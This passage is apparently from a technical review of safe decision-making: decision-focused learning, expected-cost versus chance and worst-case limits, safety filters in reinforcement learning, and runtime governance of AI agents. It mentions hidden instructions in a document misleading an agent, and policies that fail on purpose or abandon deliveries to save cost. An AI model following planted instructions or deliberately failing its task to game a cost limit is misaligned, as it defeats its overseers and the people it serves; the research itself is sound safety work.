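Here ĉ is the predicted list of costs, c is the true one, and w*(c) is the best decision if the costs are c. The forecast of 31 minutes has a regret of 30 − 28 = 2.

Regret is hard to train on because its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the usual training methods rely on the slope to improve the forecast. For example, moving the forecast from 31 to 30.5 minutes does not change the regret, which falls only when the forecast drops below 30. Researchers therefore train on smoother substitutes.

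Liu also explains that training on regret helps when the model can't represent the true relation, as when a straight line has to fit a curve, because it moves the errors to places where they don't affect decisions. If the model can represent the relation, ordinary training for accuracy learns more efficiently, because regret discards much of the information in each observation.

### Predicting the limits themselves

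A solver needs only the average costs when the costs are uncertain, the limits are known, and the total cost is linear in the decision. When the limits themselves are uncertain, using their averages can produce a decision that violates them. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one, and half of all roads are wet. The average braking rate is 3.75 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 53 metres. A car that starts braking at that distance hits the wall on every wet road, where it needs 80 metres to stop. Liu notes that problems with uncertain limits require a decision that meets the limits in every scenario, or at least with a stated probability.

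Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, train a predictor for this case with two penalties. The first applies when the resulting decision breaks the true constraints, and the second when the predicted constraints exclude the best decision. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At α = 1 only the first penalty counts, so a model that predicts a knapsack's capacity may learn to predict so little that the solver packs nothing.

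Mandi and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a packing problem with 50 items, and on buying ores to make brass. When they trained the model only for accuracy, 33%, 60% and 53% of the decisions broke a constraint. With α = 0.8, the figures fell to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the decisions that met the constraints were further from the best possible. The method still doesn't guarantee that any particular decision will meet the constraints. As with any fixed penalty, a designer also can't tell in advance what failure rate a given α will produce.

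### A wrong model that gives the right action

For systems that act repeatedly, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, worked out what a model of the dynamics has to get right. In Bellman's equation, the model matters only through the expected value of the next state. A policy computed from the model is therefore optimal for the real system if

E V*(s′) − E V*(ŝ′) = Δ  for every state and action

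where s′ is the real next state, ŝ′ is the predicted one, V* is the real system's optimal value function, and Δ is a constant. The model may be wrong about the next state as long as it misjudges the value by the same amount every time. Adding a constant to every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest. One consequence is that a model without any randomness can be optimal for a random system.

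A model that accurately predicts the average outcome can still lead to bad decisions. In one example, a battery's charge lies between 0 and 1, and buying energy costs twice what selling it earns. At each step, the household's own production and use shift the charge by up to 0.05 either way. The model that best predicts the average charge leaves out this shift because it averages to zero, so the best policy under that model is to sell until the charge is exactly zero. The shift then takes the charge below zero about half the time, at a heavy penalty, so a good policy keeps some energy in reserve.

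Anand and colleagues also simulated a house in Trondheim, Norway, where an MPC controller ran the heat pumps. Adjusting the controller's ordinary fitted model by reinforcement learning improved a combined score for electricity cost and comfort by about 9%. The researchers expect smaller benefits when a controller only has to hold a system near a target, because a model that predicts the average outcome is then often close to optimal. This helps explain why MPC works well with ordinary models in many factories and robots.

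The theorem is about performance, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically address safety or constraint satisfaction. If violations carry an infinite penalty, a model that satisfies the condition must reflect the limits. But checking the condition requires V*, and anyone who has V* can already read the safe set from it.

### An explicit rule for choosing actions

Sun's framework describes a *decision point* by three things: a list A of possible actions, a context c that contains everything relevant to the choice, and a decision function δ that maps the context to an action. One version of the function is

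δ(c) = the action a in F(c) that maximises R(a, c) − Σ λₖ Cₖ(a, c)

where F(c) is the set of feasible actions, R is the reward, each Cₖ is a cost such as money or delay, and λₖ is its weight. The context may include a language model's estimates, which can be wrong. But the same context always leads to the same action, so an engineer can check whether the estimate, the rule or the execution caused a failure.

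For example, suppose a company can send each question to a small model, which is right 80% of the time and costs 1 cent, or to a large one, which is right 95% of the time and costs 10 cents. If a right answer is worth 1 and each cent has a weight of 0.01, the small model scores 0.79 and the large one 0.85. With a weight of 0.02, the small model scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.75.

These weights work like the multiplier λ in constrained reinforcement learning and have the same limitation. To spend an average of 4 cents per question, the company should send a third of its questions to the large model. If the questions are all alike, no fixed weight achieves this, because every question goes to the large model when the weight is below about 0.017 and to the small one when it is above. Sun's rule doesn't randomise, but it could still meet the budget if the context included the amount spent so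 far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do something similar by giving the policy λ as an input. Strictly, a cost weight is a Lagrange multiplier only if somebody has tuned it to meet a budget, and otherwise it is an ordinary penalty.

### Scheduling, searching and retrieving

Sun compared the design with systems in which a single prompt leaves the choice of action to the language model. In the first task, the system has six turns to book a meeting and needs the date, start time, duration and attendees. On each turn it can ask the user a question or try to book. In the decision-centric version, one model call marks which details the user has given. Under a fixed rule, the system then tries to book if it has all four, and otherwise asks for everything missing in one question. After a failed booking, it has to ask the user a question before it tries again.

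The table gives the percentage of successful bookings with two small language models, IBM's Granite 4 Micro and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each figure comes from 10 or 20 runs.

| Details missing | Granite, single prompt | Granite, explicit rule | Llama, single prompt | Llama, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 45 | 90 |
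| 4 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The explicit rule does much better, but not all of the difference comes from separating the decision. Only the version with the explicit rule banned blind retries. Its prompt for marking the details also gave "Jack's usual slot" as an example of an unusable date, and the same phrase appears in one of the test requests. The single prompt contained no such hint.

The Llama results are better evidence that engineers can find and repair faults in such a system. In the main failures where one detail was missing, the system correctly identified that detail as the duration and correctly chose to ask, but it wrote a question about the date or time. Sun tightened only the instruction for writing questions, and success rose from 75% to 100%.

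In the second task, the system must find one person among 200 from a partial description, by asking for more details or looking at candidates' profiles. The explicit rule succeeded every time in all five scenarios. The single prompt did nearly as well in most of them but succeeded only 35% of the time in the last, where looking at a wrong profile also rules out other candidates. Describing the decision rule in the prompt made no difference. But the explicit rule used a shortened list of candidates that the prompt never received. A designer could have included that list in the prompt, so this result shows the value of tracking the state more than that of a separate rule.

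The third task is the fairest comparison, because both versions used the same language model and saw the same passages. The system starts with three passages and can fetch more twice, up to a total of nine, before it has to stop. In the single-prompt version, the model chooses directly whether to stop. In the explicit-threshold version, the model estimates the probability that the passages contain the answer, and a fixed threshold determines the next action. For 50 of the 150 questions, the answer was missing at first but available within the limit. The single-prompt version succeeded on 12–14% of these and the explicit-threshold version on 86–88% (Sun's text and table differ slightly). In 64% of the single-prompt version's failures, the model's output included a statement that the answer was absent, but the system stopped anyway.

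This is the best evidence for the decision-centred position, because the assessment was right and only the action was wrong. Still, a rule that always fetched nine passages would have found all 50 answers. The threshold's advantage over that rule is that it saves effort. It fetched additional passages an average of 1.34 times for these questions and 0.62 times for questions that needed no additional passages.

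Sun accepts that stronger models may narrow these gaps. Both models in the tests were small, and Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The argument that engineers can inspect and repair an explicit rule doesn't depend on those figures.

### Checking at the moment of action

An action that passes a check may no longer be acceptable when the system carries it out. Suppose an account holds €100 and an agent asks to pay €80. The check passes, but another agent then pays €50 from the same account, and the €80 payment overdraws it by €30. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that no system that checks and acts in two separate steps can rule this out if outside events can change the state in between. Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The check and the payment have to form one indivisible step, for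 instance by locking the account to other agents until both are complete.

Fernandez defines admissibility as a test on both the action and the state at the moment the action takes effect. Access-control tools such as Open Policy Agent and AWS IAM can't guarantee admissibility on their own, because other software carries out the action after they approve it, and the state may have changed by then. Human approval has the same weakness. If an agent requests a payment in the morning and a manager approves it in the afternoon, the system has to check the current balance in the same step as the payment.

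Programmers have long known this problem as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof is mainly useful for ruling out some repairs, such as a more detailed policy or fresher data. It doesn't cover a safety margin, which control engineers would try first, because Fernandez assumes that the check never refuses an action that is admissible at that moment, and a check with a margin does refuse some. If other payments in the gap can't exceed €50 in total, the system can require a balance of €130 before approving €80, without needing a lock. Robust MPC handles disturbances in the same way. For a car, a margin is the only option, since nothing can freeze its position between the measurement and the braking.

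*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates judging an action from enforcing the judgement. One component judges each action, using a record of the session and of everyone who delegated the task. Controls on the network, identities, devices and data then enforce the decision, and the action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the component can pause, change, postpone or undo it, refer it to a person, or reduce the agent's permissions.

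In this design, an agent can take only the actions permitted to everyone in its chain of delegation. If an employee who may read and pay invoices delegates to a planning agent that may only read them, no agent further down the chain can pay an invoice. This holds even if hidden instructions in a document mislead one of the agents, just as a safety filter works whatever policy it is applied to.

Tallam makes a strong case for judging sequences as well as single actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email another company, but it shouldn't email the company after reading the file. A tool that checks each request alone can't enforce such a rule. In tests of the judging component, the limits on delegated authority held in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam gives arguments, but not formal proofs, for the main properties of the full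 design and has not yet tested it on a benchmark with live agents.

Working papers on "Decision Engineering Science" make broader claims. *Decision Engineering Science* (2026) proposes a new discipline for engineering the decision process itself, and *Decision Engineering Science From Prediction to Decision* argues for a unified architecture that goes beyond predictive models. The framework also calls for a check when the system commits to an action. These proposals are conceptual, so Fernandez's proof is a better reason to adopt such a check.

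### Old parts and new ones

Most parts of these designs have counterparts in the older traditions:

| Decision-centred AI | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Context | State, or an estimate of it |
| Feasible set F(c) | Available actions U(x), or an action mask |
| Cost weights | Penalties, or Lagrange multipliers if tuned to a budget |
| Check at execution | Monitor in a safety filter |
| Refusal or referral to a person | Fallback policy |
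| Record of the session | A state that includes past events, as in some shields |
| Training on decision quality | Tuning an MPC model by the controller's performance |

The chain of delegation is new. Control engineers have not needed one, because a car's brakes work no matter who presses the pedal. The emphasis on tracing a failure to one component is also a substantive change, because a single call to a language model hides distinctions that are explicit in a conventional controller.

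The check at execution is the weakest match. The monitor in a safety filter tests whether the system can still stay safe after the action. Fernandez's test covers only the present state and the proposed action, so an action that passes is permitted but not necessarily safe. Suppose a firm has €100,000 in its account, owes €60,000 in wages on Friday, and can count on €20,000 from a customer before then. A rule against overdrafts lets an agent pay up to €100,000 in invoices today, and an indivisible check enforces that rule perfectly. But the firm must keep €40,000 to cover the wages, so paying more than €60,000 today is unsafe.

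A decision layer could enforce the €60,000 limit just as easily. But somebody would first have to calculate the limit, which requires a model of future income and bills, just as calculating the car's safe set requires a model of its brakes. Fernandez leaves gradual drift across individually admissible actions to a separate paper. Tallam's session rules can block a dangerous sequence that somebody has foreseen, but they don't establish that the agent still has an acceptable way to finish its task.

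Sun's meeting task has dead ends too. If two details are missing and two turns remain, the system must ask about both in one question to have a turn left for booking. The explicit rule always asks about everything missing, which is the safe choice, but it doesn't account for the number of turns left. When Llama's questions were about the wrong details, the system ran out of turns even though each question was permitted.

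Refusing an action can also be unsafe. In Fernandez's model, a refusal leaves the state unchanged, and Tallam's design blocks an action whenever a relevant control fails to confirm it. This works well when doing nothing is harmless. But a moving car keeps rolling if nobody brakes, and a firm that blocks every payment will fail to pay its staff. Neither design shows that refusal is an adequate fallback policy.

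A method for finding such rules already exists in *supervisory control*, a branch of control theory for systems that change in discrete steps. Fernandez borrows its distinction between events that a controller can prevent and events that it can't. In supervisory control, the controller must also block an action early enough that no unpreventable event can later cause a violation, much as a shield does. Sun, Fernandez and Tallam don't take this step, although some other guardrails for language-model agents look several actions ahead.

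## Should a limit hold on average or on every run?

Supervisory control rules out every violation, however unlikely, while a crash budget lets the delivery vehicle crash on 1% of its trips. Several other kinds of limit fall between them, and in some cases the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

### Six kinds of limit

Suppose cₜ is the cost at step t and C is the total cost of a run. X is the set of states that meet the constraint, wₜ is the disturbance at step t, and W is the set of disturbances the engineer has assumed possible. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the limits are:

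| Limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Chance constraint over a whole run | P(xₜ in X for every t) ≥ 1 − δ, or P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Conditional value-at-risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| Probability one | P(xₜ in X for every t) = 1 |
| Worst case | xₜ in X for every t, whatever disturbances in W occur |

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, where α is the share of runs that count as the worst:

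CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of runs does not exceed. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in which 90 of 100 runs have zero cost and the other 10 each have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, but the CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. The policy therefore meets a budget of 25 on average, but each of its 10 worst runs has a cost of four times that budget.

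This policy also meets a chance constraint that 90% of runs cost no more than 25. It would still do so if the ten bad runs cost 1,000 each, although the mean would then be 100. A chance constraint limits how often runs go over the budget but not by how much, so neither it nor an expected-cost budget implies the other. Other limits do imply one another:

- Limits on each step's expected cost that add up to d keep the expected total within d. The reverse fails, because a policy can concentrate its cost in a few steps.
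- If the CVaR is at most d, so is the mean, and at least a share 1 − α of runs cost no more than d.
- If disturbances never leave W, worst-case safety implies safety with probability one, which implies every chance constraint on the same states.
- If the cost counts violations, an expected budget of zero is equivalent to safety with probability one.

Oh and colleagues therefore describe their zero-failure problem as a limiting case of the constrained Markov decision process. The difference between limits on average and limits on every run also shrinks when a run can contain only one violation. A delivery trip ends at the first crash, so the 1% budget is already a chance constraint with δ = 0.01, and the only remaining dispute is whether δ may be above zero.

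### From one step to a whole run

If N is the number of violations in a run, Markov's inequality gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

because every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A policy that averages 0.01 violations per run therefore has violations on at most 1% of runs. The inequality also bounds large costs, since P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C]/k. With a budget of 25, at most a quarter of runs can cost 100 or more, but every run may contain a violation.

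Small risks at each step add up quickly. If the risk of a violation is 1 in 10,000 per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the risk over all 10,000 steps to 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that limit the risk of each output. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a chatbot that gives harmful responses less than 1% of the time. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

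Engineers often estimate the risk of a violation during a run by adding up the risks of its steps. By Boole's inequality, this sum can't be an underestimate. It is nearly exact for small independent risks, but too cautious when violations come in clusters. Suppose a car that drifts out of its lane stays out for 100 steps. Limiting the expected number of violating steps to 0.01 per run then lets it drift out on only one run in 10,000, which is a hundred times stricter than a 1% limit on the risk of the run.

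Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid this by counting only the first violation. They extend the state to record whether the run has been safe so far. The expected count then equals the probability of any violation, so methods for expected-cost budgets can enforce the chance constraint.

Discounting causes the opposite error. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a suitable budget for discounted violations implies a chance constraint, but the guarantee weakens as the discount factor falls. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a violation at the last step counts for less than a hundredth of one at the first, so a budget designed for a 1% risk guarantees only that the risk is below about 30%.

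In some theorems, "high probability" refers to the randomness of learning rather than the share of safe runs. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every policy the method selects during training meets its expected-cost budget with high probability, but individual runs may still exceed that budget.

### The case for averages

A limit on the average suits costs that add up across runs, such as brake wear, energy and money. If a van's brake pads last for a fixed total amount of braking, its owner has no reason to forbid one hard trip that several easy ones offset. The same is true of a company that pays a monthly bill for its AI agents' computing. An average limit is less suitable when each request has its own allowance, because, as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out, an agent can meet a limit on expected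 cost and still frequently exceed the allowance.

Zero risk may also be unattainable. Suppose the car's deceleration is constant during each stop but varies between stops, following a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car needs about 47 metres to keep the risk of a crash to one in a thousand, 52 metres for one in a million and 57 metres for one in a billion. No distance reduces the risk to zero, because a normal distribution allows for arbitrarily weak braking. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, given that each thousandfold reduction here requires about five more metres.

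If a run never ends, any constant risk of failure per step makes failure certain. Lin and colleagues therefore have an emergency controller maximise the long-run survival rate Λ, where the probability of staying safe for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ. Cordiano and colleagues show that, even with unbounded disturbances, the total risk can stay small if the risk per step falls fast enough, for example because disturbances shrink as the system approaches its target. If the risk is 0.5% at the first step and halves at every later one, the total risk is above zero but never exceeds 1%.

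### The case for every run

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that an optimal policy under an expected-cost budget can offset rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent overcaution, much as the delivery vehicle mixes its two routes. Averaging makes sense for brake wear but not for fatal crashes, which careful trips can't undo.

Engineers also have to define an operational design domain, but a crash rate doesn't identify any conditions under which the system never fails. If a vehicle is allowed a 1% crash rate, an investigator can't tell from one crash whether anything went wrong, whereas a crash under a worst-case guarantee means that a disturbance exceeded its bounds, or that the model or the software was wrong. Oh and colleagues add that engineers can assume bounded disturbances for safety and still use probabilities to maximise the expected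 reward.

The bounds are only assumptions, as defenders of chance constraints can point out, but so is the shape of the distribution. The figure of 57 metres for a risk of one in a billion depends on the normal distribution being right six standard deviations from the mean, where there is hardly ever any data. An engineer who assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s² gets the same 57 metres. At such low risks, the choice between the two approaches may make little difference to the design.

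### How often trained policies exceed their budgets

Much of the recent evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or push objects among hazards, and its locomotion tasks impose a speed limit. Violations add to the cost at each step, and the usual cost limit is 25 per run of up to 1,000 steps.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared limits on the mean cost with limits on the expected excess, E[max(C − b, 0)], where b is the budget. They trained some policies for one fixed budget and others for a range of budgets, and gave all of them the cost so far as an input. The results for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals, with a budget of 25, come from 5,000 test runs for each policy type:

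| Limit in training | Reward | Mean cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, range of budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Excess, range of budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Mean, fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Excess, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The policies limited by mean cost kept to their budget on average but exceeded it on about a third of runs. Training had worked, but a mean just below the budget usually leaves many runs above it. With the range of budgets, limiting the excess removed three quarters of the overruns and reduced the reward by only 2%. On a harder task in which the robot has to press buttons, the same change reduced overruns from 44.1% to 17.4%, but the reward fell by about a third.

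Formally, an expected excess of zero means that no run exceeds the budget. The trained policies still exceeded it on up to 9.4% of runs in the table, so setting a stricter limit doesn't ensure that a neural network will meet it. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, by Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), identifies one obstacle. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations from which to learn which situations are dangerous.

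Tetteh and Fleming tested five expected-cost algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. This is weaker evidence against limits on average cost than it seems, because only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task met the budget on average. That combination, Constrained Policy Optimization on a goal-reaching task, had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

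They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the same goal-reaching task, including limits on CVaR. The reward collapsed before the CVaR fell below about 130. But in locomotion, their own method kept the CVaR within the budget in every training run for three of the four robots. They suggest that a policy can control its worst runs only where safe, well-rewarded runs are common.

However, a policy can earn a high reward on this goal-reaching task while keeping the average cost of its worst tenth of runs within budget. The fixed-budget policy that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained with a limit on the excess earned 23.3, compared with about 25 for the high-reward policies in the other study. Its mean cost was 1.9, and costs can't be negative, so its worst tenth of runs can't have averaged more than 19, which is within the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained for three times as many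 steps, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Learning to limit rare failures

Under a chance constraint on total cost, the best action depends on how much of the budget remains. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, include the remaining budget b in the state. The probability q of exceeding the budget then satisfies a Bellman-style equation:

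q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, t + 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and b′ is the budget left after action a. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. A learner can therefore use the same data to check many policies.

For S states and A actions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

S · A · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

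apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is the safety margin in the violation probability. The first term is the same as for an ordinary problem without constraints. Halving the safety margin quadruples the second. Lu and Yi also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. However, they assume that a planner can find the best policy once the data are in, which may take far too long in large problems.

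CVaR methods need an estimate of the worst costs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that one well-known method assumes a normal distribution, which fails when costs form separate clusters. In the example with ten bad runs out of 100, the standard deviation is 30, so a normal distribution would give a CVaR of about 63 instead of the actual 100. Newer methods estimate the quantiles of the cost distribution directly.

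Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. At each update, their method finds the change ξ to the policy's parameters that is closest to the one favoured by the reward and satisfies

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where V is the expected cost minus its limit, and α and β are positive constants. This is like a control barrier function's condition, but it limits how fast the *policy* may approach the constraint during training. In simulated squatting, the method had fewer runs with violations than a Lagrangian method and earned a similar reward. Training directly on whether a whole run was safe tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they used an expected-violation budget instead. The experiments did not meet all the conditions of the method's theoretical guarantee.

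Chance constraints can also make deliberate failure optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions: one has zero cost and always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If only 25% of runs have to succeed, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action with equal probability. It therefore fails on purpose in half of all runs, although always choosing the second action would double the success rate to 50%.

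Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the costs of safe runs. In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60%. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy, and its successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8. Their method reduced that average to 19.7.

### Choosing a limit

If harm adds up and can be offset, an expected-cost budget is usually enough. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer, an error its operator can correct later. But the fuel saved on a flight can't offset a crash. Some costs add up without causing failure until they reach a threshold. A drone uses energy gradually but falls when its battery is empty, so the limit has to apply to the total for each flight.

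For irreversible harm, a worst-case limit is preferable if engineers can justify bounds on the disturbances. If they can't, they need a chance constraint that covers the system's whole period of use, because a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash over 10,000 independent trips. Commercial aviation likewise sets its limit per billion flight hours very low, but not at zero.

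Engineers can also combine the two. If a car is safe under every disturbance within its bounds, and disturbances exceed those bounds on at most one trip in 100,000, its crash risk is at most one in 100,000 per trip, provided the rest of the model is right. To show with 95% confidence that disturbances exceed the bounds this rarely, they need about 300,000 trips, none with a disturbance beyond them. They can collect this data with larger safety margins, so they don't have to risk crashes to measure the rate.

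## Does a separate safety filter cost performance?

An engineer who chooses a worst-case limit can enforce it with a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The filter works with any policy because it ignores the task, but many researchers suspect that this also reduces performance, since the safe action may be a poor one for the task. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that an unsafe policy can trigger frequent or large corrections, which take the system far from its intended behaviour. A policy that doesn't account for the filter may also propose the same unsafe action repeatedly, causing jerky motion that engineers call *chattering*.

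The braking car shows that the loss can be large. Suppose a designer trains a policy to minimise u² in a simulation without a wall, then adds a least-restrictive filter. The policy learns to coast, so from 60 metres at 20 m/s, the filtered stop has a cost of 100, compared with 59 for the gentlest safe stop. The filter works correctly, and the extra cost of 41 arises because the policy was trained without the wall.

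### The nearest safe action may not be the best one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) examines projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The paper begins with Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates Q(s, a), the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and then picks the action with the lowest Q.

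Suppose a robot has two motors that should ideally get 6 units of power each, but its battery can safely supply only 10 in total. Let Q be the square of the first motor's shortfall plus nine times the square of the second's, so lower is better. Projection chooses the nearest safe action, which gives each motor 5 units and makes Q equal to 1 + 9 = 10. The best safe action gives the first motor 4.2 units and the second 5.8, which reduces Q to 3.6. Projection does poorly here because distance weights both shortfalls equally, while Q weights the second motor's more heavily.

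Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe actions. They prove that the resulting policy is the best safe one if Q is accurate for safe actions. The learner never tries unsafe actions, so it may misjudge them and wrongly rate one as best. They did not investigate how much projection typically reduces performance.

*Policy-gradient* methods repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the expected total. If a filter changes the actions, the usual estimate of this direction can be biased. For a deterministic policy, Gros and colleagues correct the estimate with a matrix M, which removes changes that the projection would cancel. For a random policy, the estimate should combine the probability of the *proposed* action with the merit of the *executed* one.

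### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues reply that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. They compare two decision problems. In the *safety-critical* process, the policy maximises expected discounted reward and may choose only safe actions. In the *filtered* process, the policy may propose any action, and a filter φ turns each action a proposed in state s into the executed action φ(s, a). The learner treats the filter as part of the environment.

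They assume a least-restrictive filter, which they call *perfect*. It meets two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set:

- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The replacement can be the nearest safe action, full braking or any other safe action. The theorem is that learning in the filtered process is always safe, that the usual convergence guarantees still apply, and that an optimal policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy. The proof has four steps:

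1. Every run starts in the maximal safe set, and the filter executes only safe actions. The system therefore never leaves the set, however bad the policy is.
2. The filter's output depends only on the state and the proposal, and the rule stays the same over time. The filtered process is therefore an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on all such processes converges on this one, provided it still explores enough.
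3. The best value in the filtered process satisfies V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]. In the safety-critical process, the maximum is over safe actions only, with a in place of φ(s, a). Trying every proposal produces exactly the set of safe actions, so the two maxima are equal. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two processes have the same best value.
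4. The learned policy and its filter earn the same total in the real system as in the filtered process. If the policy is within ε of the best value there, it is also within ε of the best safe policy.

When the learner in the motor example trains with the filter, proposing 6 and 6 has a cost of 10 and proposing 4.2 and 5.8 has a cost of 3.6, so it learns to propose 4.2 and 5.8. In their 2020 paper, Gros and colleagues attributed the loss of performance to learning that disregards the projection. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Oh and colleagues, although Oh and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the belief that filtering limits performance.

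The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best *safe* policy. For the delivery vehicle, a perfect filter would block the fast route, and earnings would fall from 10 to 6. The zero-crash limit causes this loss, and any other method of enforcing the limit would reduce earnings at least as much.

Whether the learner records the proposed or the executed action also matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training value estimates on executed actions, because training on proposals would credit outcomes to actions the system never took. Oh and colleagues record proposals instead, which is consistent because their learner estimates the value of making a proposal, including whatever the filter does to it.

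Two later papers use the same separation. *FAITH* (2026) has a similar equivalence result and trains the filter and the task policy in separate modules, with no safety term in the task reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the idea to a competitive game between robots. Its policies train with the filter they will later use and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

### Tests with and without a filter

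Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that encourages varied actions, and ran each test with five random seeds.

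They used two learned filters. The *rollout* filter is a Simplex filter that simulates up to 100 steps of its fallback policy and requires the car to nearly stop without a violation. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the state is safe. For comparison, they trained policies with unfiltered SAC, where each run ended at the first violation, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO).

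Only the rollout filter had zero violations during training. The value-based filter had some because its network makes errors, but it had fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations in the Goal task, and SAC had the most in the Circle task. Both filters matched SAC's reward in the Goal task, while CPO earned much less within the 100,000-step budget but caught up with further training. In the Circle task, the rollout filter earned clearly more than every other method, even after CPO trained for longer.

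This last result suggests that ordinary training had not found the best policy, since an unfiltered policy could take the same actions as the filtered one. Oh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: high speeds near the wall make unsafe exploration common in the Circle task, and the filter concentrates training on useful runs.

The experiments are encouraging but test the theorem only indirectly. The rollout filter isn't perfect, because it rejects a safe action if its particular fallback policy can't bring the car to rest in time. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, which began after Oh and colleagues had trained the safety policy for 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times the number allotted to the Goal task. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks in the same environment without repeating that training.

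*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested more directly what happens when the filter is added only after training. A small simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure. All the policies used a predictive safety filter in the final test. Some had also been trained with it. Their training runs each started from a safe state, and each correction incurred a penalty of w times its squared size. The maximum reward was 250.

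| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Rate of change of controls, with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
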